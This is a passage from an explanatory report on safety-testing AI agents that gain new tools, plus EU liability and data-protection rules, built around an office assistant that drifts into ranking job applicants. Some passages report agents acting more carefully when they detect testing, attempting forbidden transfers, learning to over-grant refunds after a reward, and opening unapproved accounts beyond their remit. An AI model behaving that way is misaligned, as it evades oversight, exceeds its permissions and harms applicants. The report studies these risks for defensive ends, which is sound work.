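An agent can pass a test and then fail it on the next attempt, even if nothing has changed, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains. One good run therefore says little. If each run has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate of harm that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

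(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 300 runs cause no harm, the provider can claim that the rate of harmful runs is at most 1%. To claim a rate of at most 0.1%, it needs 3,000 harmless runs. One harmful run among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. If the provider then fixes the fault, it has changed the agent again and should start a new count.

Whether 1% is good enough depends on how much the agent is used and how serious the harm is. In a company with 2,000 applicants a year, 1% could mean 20 people harmed. The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Testing the assistant 300 times on the same ten CVs reveals little about how it treats other applicants.

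Testing for unfairness needs a different calculation, because unfairness usually appears as a difference between groups rather than as one obviously harmful run. Suppose the assistant picks 30% of applicants without a career gap for interview but 25% of equally good applicants with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need about 1,250 test applications in each group. It could use fewer if it tested pairs of CVs that are identical except for the gap.

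*AgentAssay* (2026) gives an example in which testing 50 scenarios 100 times each takes 5,000 runs every time the agent changes. Sequential testing, in which the tester stops as soon as the results are clear, saves about half of the runs. The paper reports that combining it with other techniques cuts costs by a factor of 5 to 20 without weakening the statistical guarantees. For rare harms, stopping early helps mainly when the agent is clearly unsafe, because a safe agent still needs about 3,000 runs without harm to support a claim that the harm occurs in at most 0.1% of runs.

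### Testing combinations

The assistant's four changes could also occur in other combinations. For example, another customer might connect the scheduling service but not the ranking service. Each change is either present or absent, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 configurations besides the original. Testing each one 300 times would take 4,500 runs, and supporting a rate of 0.1% for every configuration would take 45,000.

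Even then, one of the 15 results could be misleading. A configuration that causes harm in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of causing none in 300 runs. If all 15 were that bad, there would be a 54% chance that at least one showed no harm. To be 95% confident in all 15 limits at once, the provider would need about 570 harm-free runs for each, or 8,550 in total.

Testing each addition separately would take much less work but, like reviewing each tool separately, it can miss harm that arises only in combination. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built cases in which one skill finds a target and another acts on it. The skills caused almost no harm separately, but together they led to a harmful outcome in up to 33.6% of runs. The researchers chose skills that could be harmful in combination, so the rate for random pairs would be lower.

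There are several ways to reduce the work, each with its own assumption.

| Approach | Runs for the four changes, at 300 per configuration | What it assumes | How it could fail for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only the configurations that occurred, in order | 4 × 300 = 1,200 | No customer adds the tools in another order | Another company connects only the scheduling service |
| Treat the ranking service and the script as one type of tool | 7 × 300 = 2,100 | Tools of the same type have the same effects | A ranking leaves the choice to a recruiter, but the script makes it |
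| Test every single change and every pair | 10 × 300 = 3,000 | No harm needs three changes together | An unfair invitation can depend on the ranking service, the script and the scheduling service |
| Test only the most permissive set | 1 × 300 = 300 | Removing a tool never makes the agent more dangerous | Without the scheduling service, the assistant might open an account with a worse one |
| Spread 300 runs over all 15 configurations | 300 | Only the average risk matters | Each configuration gets 20 runs, so one could still cause harm in about 14% of them |

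Grouping tools by effect is reasonable for simple services, such as two calendars with the same permissions. But a similar description is not enough reason to group two tools. Cheng and colleagues found that a skill ranked lower for relevance beat the top-ranked one in 23.19% of their comparisons. The provider should test at least two tools from each group and split the group if the results differ.

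The most permissive set is the best place to start, because it gives the agent the most ways to cause harm. But an agent may use each tool less often or less well when it has many. In SkillsBench, tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, while those with four or more gained only 10.1. Testing the assistant with all eight of its tools could therefore miss a problem that appears when it has five.

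Limiting the combinations the harness allows is more reliable, because the provider does not have to guess how the forbidden ones would behave. For example, the harness could forbid pairing a tool that judges people with one that acts on the result, which the manifest check only flags. The ban has to cover tools the assistant writes itself, or a saved script could replace the forbidden tool.

### When a clean test is misleading

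Test tools are often simpler than real ones. A simulated ranking service might return a neat list every time, while the real service is sometimes slow, returns errors or suddenly changes its method. Test results also depend on the state the agent starts from. Zhao and colleagues tested two agents that worked on the same files one after the other. When they tested the second agent alone in a clean workspace, it broke the rules in 17.8% of runs, compared with 11.5% in the real sequence. When it started from a saved copy of the first agent's work, the rate was about 11.9%. The clean start exaggerated the risk here, but in other cases it could hide one. The assistant's tests should therefore start from a copy of its current files and memory.

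A more realistic test can also be more dangerous, as the break-ins during developers' own tests showed. The provider should use closed copies of outside services where possible and fictional applicants elsewhere.

An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing or watching it. When Zhao and colleagues told one agent about a gate that ended risky runs, the gate stopped 181 of 400 runs, about 7 percentage points more than when the agent did not know about it. Nobody could have predicted this from the old logs. If an agent recognises tests and is more careful during them, even 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. The provider can remove obvious signs of a test, such as applicants called "Test Person", and compare the agent's actions in tests with those in live logs, but this may not be enough for a capable model.

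Testers can also miss risk by counting only completed harm. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older models a bank-transfer tool and a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one group of tests, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the system blocked them, but completed them in only 41% when the system allowed them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 24 of the 50 runs that became unsafe never achieved the harmful goal. A provider should also count blocked and failed attempts, because similar attempts may succeed with the next tool.

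Random testing is particularly weak for rare, severe harms. If irreversible calls are as rare as the 0.8% in Anthropic's sample, 3,000 random calls would include about 24 of them, and seeing no harm in those 24 would only support an upper limit of about 12% on how often such calls cause harm. The provider should test more of these situations, then adjust the results for how often they occur in real use. For some very serious harms, even this would take too many runs. To show that the assistant deletes the whole applicant database less than once in a million runs, the provider would need about three million runs without such a deletion. Removing the assistant's permission to delete records would take far less work.

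### Testing the assistant on day 40

The provider's terms exclude recruitment, so its simplest response is to disconnect the new tools. If it allowed recruitment instead, it could start with these tests.

| What to test | How | What the test cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant-tracking system | Use a copy filled with fictional applicants and compare every record before and after each run | Mistakes with unusual real records |
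| CV-ranking service | Submit pairs of CVs that differ in one detail, such as a career gap | Whether the service keeps the CVs or later changes its method |
| Interview script | Run it directly on thousands of invented rankings, without the model | Whether the assistant uses it at the right time |
| Scheduling service | Use a closed copy and count every attempt to open another account or store a key | How the assistant would deal with real registration pages |
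| The whole chain | Run complete hiring tasks from a copy of the day-40 files, with and without the assistant's memory | Rare harms, and behaviour that changes when the assistant suspects a test |

The script takes the least work to test because it is ordinary software that should give the same answer each time. The full chain takes the most, but only testing the full chain can show whether a small bias in the ranking determines who receives an invitation.

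Comparing runs with and without memory helps find the cause of a problem. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) attributes a violation to memory only if the matching run without memory is safe and the researchers can trace the unsafe content to something the agent remembered. To detect leaks, the study places unique strings in confidential files and searches the agent's answers, saved files and tool calls for them. The provider could do the same with made-up phone numbers in fictional CVs, and so check for leaks without relying on another language model's judgment.

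These tests would also give the provider the baseline for recruitment that it lacked at release. The provider should repeat some of them regularly even if nobody adds another tool, because memory can change an agent suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and checked the agent every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it dropped sharply. A few rounds earlier, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it had learned to give refunds too freely. This was a single simulation with ten test questions per check, but a provider that tested only at round 50 would have missed the problem.

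A provider can turn a real failure into a permanent test. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a program that records an agent's run, then replays some steps from the record and runs the others live with new code. They tried it on six recorded failures with simulated model responses. It caught every deliberately broken tool version that let the recorded unsafe action through, while tests that replayed every step caught none. If an applicant complained on day 90, the provider could replay the ranking service's original answer and run the corrected script live to check whether the same applicant would now get an interview.

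## Settling who is responsible for a change

Tests can show that a new tool makes an agent unsafe or unfair, but they can't show which organisation must fix it. In the EU, the AI Act determines who must assess the changed agent, product liability law determines who must compensate people it injures, and data protection law determines who is responsible for the personal data it uses. Different organisations can be responsible under each law for the same change.

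### How a customer becomes a provider

The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives three ways in which a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on a provider's duties:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

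CERRE gives an example of the third. A company licenses a general-purpose assistant, sends it CVs with a prepared prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has changed nothing inside the assistant, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the assistant a new purpose. It must then meet all the Act's requirements for such a provider, including a conformity assessment and technical documentation.

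The original provider stops being the provider "of that specific AI system", so it remains responsible for other customers' copies. It must give the new provider the documents, information and test access described earlier, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

This opt-out is badly drafted because it sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. Taken literally, it means that a provider that refuses to help is not released either. This is probably an accident, because the rest of the opt-out sentence mentions only the duty to help. CERRE also points out that the separate duty on suppliers in Article 25(4) has no such opt-out. A provider that doesn't have to help under one paragraph might therefore have to under the other if a customer builds the provider's assistant into a recruitment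 system.

The opt-out also makes no sense for a system that is already high-risk, since nobody can turn it into a high-risk system. So its provider apparently has to help anyone who substantially modifies it.

### When no person chose the change

Article 25 transfers duties to a third party that makes the change, but an agent does not count as a third party. If an agent connects a tool unprompted, either some organisation counts as having made the change, or nobody does and the original provider keeps its role. CERRE wants the Commission to explain how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation in whose environment it acts.

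The argument for holding the provider responsible is that it built the harness that can find tools, run scripts and store keys, and it can block those functions for every customer at once. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that some software companies in the United States have passed the work of managing risk to their users, which can undermine safety when the users lack practical control. But a provider may not know what its customer has asked the agent to do, and it has little control over a harness that runs on the customer's machines.

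The deployer sets the task, grants the first accounts, benefits from the work and can switch the agent off. But the deployer may have bought a calendar assistant without knowing it could do anything else. Treating the deployer as the provider would require it to document a system it cannot inspect, perhaps without help from the company that built it.

The case for holding the tool's host responsible is the weakest. The host of a CV-ranking service may well be the provider of a high-risk system in its own right, and should be responsible for that service. But it did not change the assistant, and it may not know that an agent is using the service. The case is stronger if the host alters its tool after the agent connects to it, for example if a booking service starts to score candidates. Even then, it would be odd to make the host responsible for the rest of the agent.

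Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands and argue that making providers disclose more information does not solve it. Schnurr observes that real supply chains are more complex and dynamic than the roles defined in the Act.

One workable approach is to hold responsible whoever could have prevented the change and had a reason to. If the provider shipped the agent with tool search switched on and no simple way to turn it off, the provider should answer for the tools the agent finds. If the deployer switched the search on, or learned of a new tool and kept using it, the deployer should be responsible. This fits the wording of Article 25 reasonably well, because a deployer that knowingly keeps a new use has arguably changed the agent's purpose. However, this approach doesn't help until someone notices the change. An assistant sold as not high-risk could be ranking applicants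 for weeks while no organisation has a provider's duties towards them.

### Compensation for defective products

The EU's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date from 9 December. The previous law, from 1985, still covers older products.

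Under the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to its recitals, software is a product even when customers reach it only online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

The Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Discrimination, privacy infringements and purely economic losses are not grounds for a claim by themselves. An applicant whom the assistant unfairly passes over would therefore have to rely on discrimination or data protection law instead.

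For the harms it covers, the Directive deals with changing products much more directly than the AI Act does. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Recital 32 adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An agent's provider therefore could not defend itself simply by showing that it had not expected the agent's behaviour.

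It also could not rely on a long list of warnings. Under Recital 31, warnings do not make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Terms of service that ban use for recruitment may protect a provider under the AI Act, but a similar ban on a dangerous use would give much less protection here.

### What the manufacturer controls

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after release. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected digital service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within their control.

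Under the Directive, a manufacturer controls a connection or modification that it makes, authorises or consents to. It also keeps control of the product itself for as long as it can supply updates. For an agent on the provider's own servers, that is as long as the agent runs.

In an example from the recitals, a television manufacturer advertises a video app that the buyer has to download from another company's website. Because the television manufacturer presented the app as part of the product, it is liable alongside the app's manufacturer if the app is defective. But a manufacturer does not consent to a connection just by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. When a person connects an outside tool to an agent, the agent's provider would usually be able to rely on this rule.

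The Directive's text does not settle who is responsible when the agent itself makes the connection. The provider could argue that it merely made connections possible. An injured person could reply that the provider's software did more than that, because it chose the tool and connected it. The injured person's argument seems stronger if the provider advertised the agent's ability to find its own tools.

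Under the rule on consent, a provider that tests and approves a catalogue of tools probably consents to their connection and so becomes liable for their defects, while a provider that lets customers connect anything may avoid that liability. This seems to give careless providers a small advantage, though they still risk liability for an agent that is unsafe by design. A careful provider can limit its exposure by keeping the catalogue short and asking each tool's host to share the cost of claims.

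### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety law, which for a high-risk system is probably the AI Act's definition. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets the first two conditions of the Blue Guide's test, which are that the change to the product was unforeseen and that it creates a new or greater risk. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect.

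A company that modifies an agent only for its own use is a borderline case. The Directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product that nobody has yet placed on the market, and the agent was already on sale. But Recital 39 treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so its first use after the change might qualify. Under Recital 40, a substantial modification through an update or an AI system's continuous learning counts as a release on the day it happens. An assistant sold in November 2026 could therefore come under the new law if it is substantially modified in 2027.

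The Directive and Article 25 both use substantial modification to shift responsibility, but they treat the original company quite differently.

| | AI Act, Article 25 | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it settles | Who must assess and document the changed system | Who compensates an injured person |
| What shifts responsibility | A substantial modification, or a new high-risk purpose | A substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control |
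| The original company | Stops being the provider of that system | Stays liable for defects that were there at release or arose within its control |
| How many can answer | Normally one provider | Several, each for the whole amount |
| A change made by the agent | No express rule | The ability to change counts in judging whether the product is defective |

The AI Act transfers responsibility to a single successor, which makes sense for paperwork that only one organisation needs to do. The Directive lets the injured person claim against as many companies as possible, and the companies can divide the cost afterwards. This works better for an agent because it doesn't require identifying a single party that modified it. However, it applies only after someone has been hurt, and only to certain injuries.

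The two laws are also linked. If a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage that occurred, the court presumes that it is defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Recital 46 extends this to products that lack legally required logging. A high-risk agent's provider could therefore lose a case that it might have won with better records.

### Why autonomy does not excuse the deployer

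Data protection authorities have taken a firmer position on agents that act alone. The UK regulator, the ICO, states in *Data protection and privacy risks* that agents are not legal entities, even if organisations try to blame them for errors, and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. NAVEX's *Key data protection considerations for agentic AI in the UK* cautions that the ICO published this in January 2026 as early thinking, not formal guidance.

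Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, reached the same conclusion in its February guidance. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains that, even if the agent handles the data, the law attributes the processing to the organisation that deploys the agent and determines the purposes and essential means of the processing. The guidance accepts that autonomy makes the roles harder to work out, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026).

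A tool host's role depends on what it does with the data. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* reports that a service which processes personal data for the agent is typically a processor, meaning it acts on the deployer's behalf. The owner of an outside register may be separately responsible, and the GDPR does not cover a service that supplies only non-personal data and cannot identify any user. The assistant's CV-ranking service would probably be a processor. The GDPR requires a contract with a processor, but the company has none because it did not know the service existed.

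An article from Conventus Law applies similar reasoning to Hong Kong, arguing that users keep just as much control over an agent that needs fewer instructions. It suggests checking, among other things, whether the organisation lets the agent run with full access or makes it ask for approval. The argument works well against companies that say they never chose a particular tool, since they chose how much freedom to give the agent. It is less fair to a company whose product offered no such choice.

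These authorities' position means that a company cannot wait for the Commission's guidelines before taking responsibility for the data its agents send out. It does not make the deployer a provider under the AI Act, because it concerns responsibility for personal data.

### What provider and deployer can agree

A contract can require notice of modifications where the AI Act does not clearly require it, and can settle many other matters in advance. The terms below are examples for the office assistant.

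| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Who may connect tools? | A named administrator at the company. The assistant's own functions for adding tools and opening accounts stay off unless the administrator switches them on in writing. |
| Who must be told? | The harness notifies both sides of every new tool, account or key. The company reports any new use, even without a new tool, and the provider gives notice before it changes the model or harness. |
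| Who suspends access? | Either side may block an addition at once. Restoring it takes the agreement of both. |
| Who keeps the records? | The provider keeps each dated manifest and approval for ten years. The company keeps the detailed logs, which contain personal data, for a shorter fixed period. |
| Who owns the accounts? | The company owns every account, including any the assistant opens, and can close it. |
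| What if the use becomes high-risk? | The company stops the use, or the provider supplies documents and test access for an agreed fee. |

The first term matters most because it makes an unprompted change the result of a recorded decision. If the assistant opens an account, the company chose the risk if the administrator had switched that function on, but the provider's control failed if the function was off.

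Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product's release, but a substantial modification can restart the ten years. If a company fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court requires it, the court presumes that the product was defective.

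The AI Act lets the AI Office publish free model terms for contracts with suppliers to high-risk systems. Because the terms would be written for those systems, the office assistant's provider could use them only as a template for its contracts with tool hosts.

### What a contract cannot shift

Article 25 lets companies reallocate the duties by contract when one of them puts its name on another's high-risk system. It has no such provision for a substantial modification or a change of purpose. A clause stating that the customer "shall never be deemed a provider" would not bind an authority. The original provider can still agree to do the conformity work for a fee, but the company that made the change remains responsible for it.

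Companies cannot limit or exclude their liability to an injured person under the Directive, but they can generally agree among themselves who finally bears the cost, subject to national law. For example, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to reclaim compensation from that company. In data protection law, each party's role depends on who actually determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, whatever the contract calls them. An agreement between the provider and the company does not bind the host of a service that the assistant found for itself.

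### Responsibility for changes 1 and 4

In change 1, someone at the company connected the applicant-tracking system. If HR wanted help with choosing applicants, the company changed the assistant's purpose and will have a provider's duties once the high-risk rules apply. If the provider's exclusion holds, the company can expect no help with those duties. The company's sensible choices are then to disconnect the system or buy a product meant for recruitment. If HR only wanted tidy records, the use may be exempt and the company remains an ordinary deployer. In both cases, the company is responsible for the applicants' data.

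The result differs if the assistant was high-risk and assessed from the start. Write access to applicants' records is then probably a substantial modification, so the company becomes the provider, but the original provider has to help it.

Responsibility for change 4 is harder to settle because nobody at the company asked for an account. Arranging interviews does not by itself give the assistant a high-risk purpose, so the new account makes nobody a provider. If the company had adopted the rankings from change 2, it would already be the provider, and the account would be a change to its own system. If the company did not know about the rankings, the original provider is the better candidate for responsibility, because its harness opened the account and the company had no say.

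Suppose applicants link their private calendars to the scheduling service, and a fault in the service deletes their family appointments. The Directive covers this loss of private data if it costs them something to put right. They could claim from the company that makes the service, and also from the assistant's provider by arguing that an agent which signs up to unvetted services is unsafe by design. The company that uses the assistant would probably not count as a manufacturer, because it modified nothing. But it would still have to explain why it sent applicants' names and email addresses to a service it did not know about.
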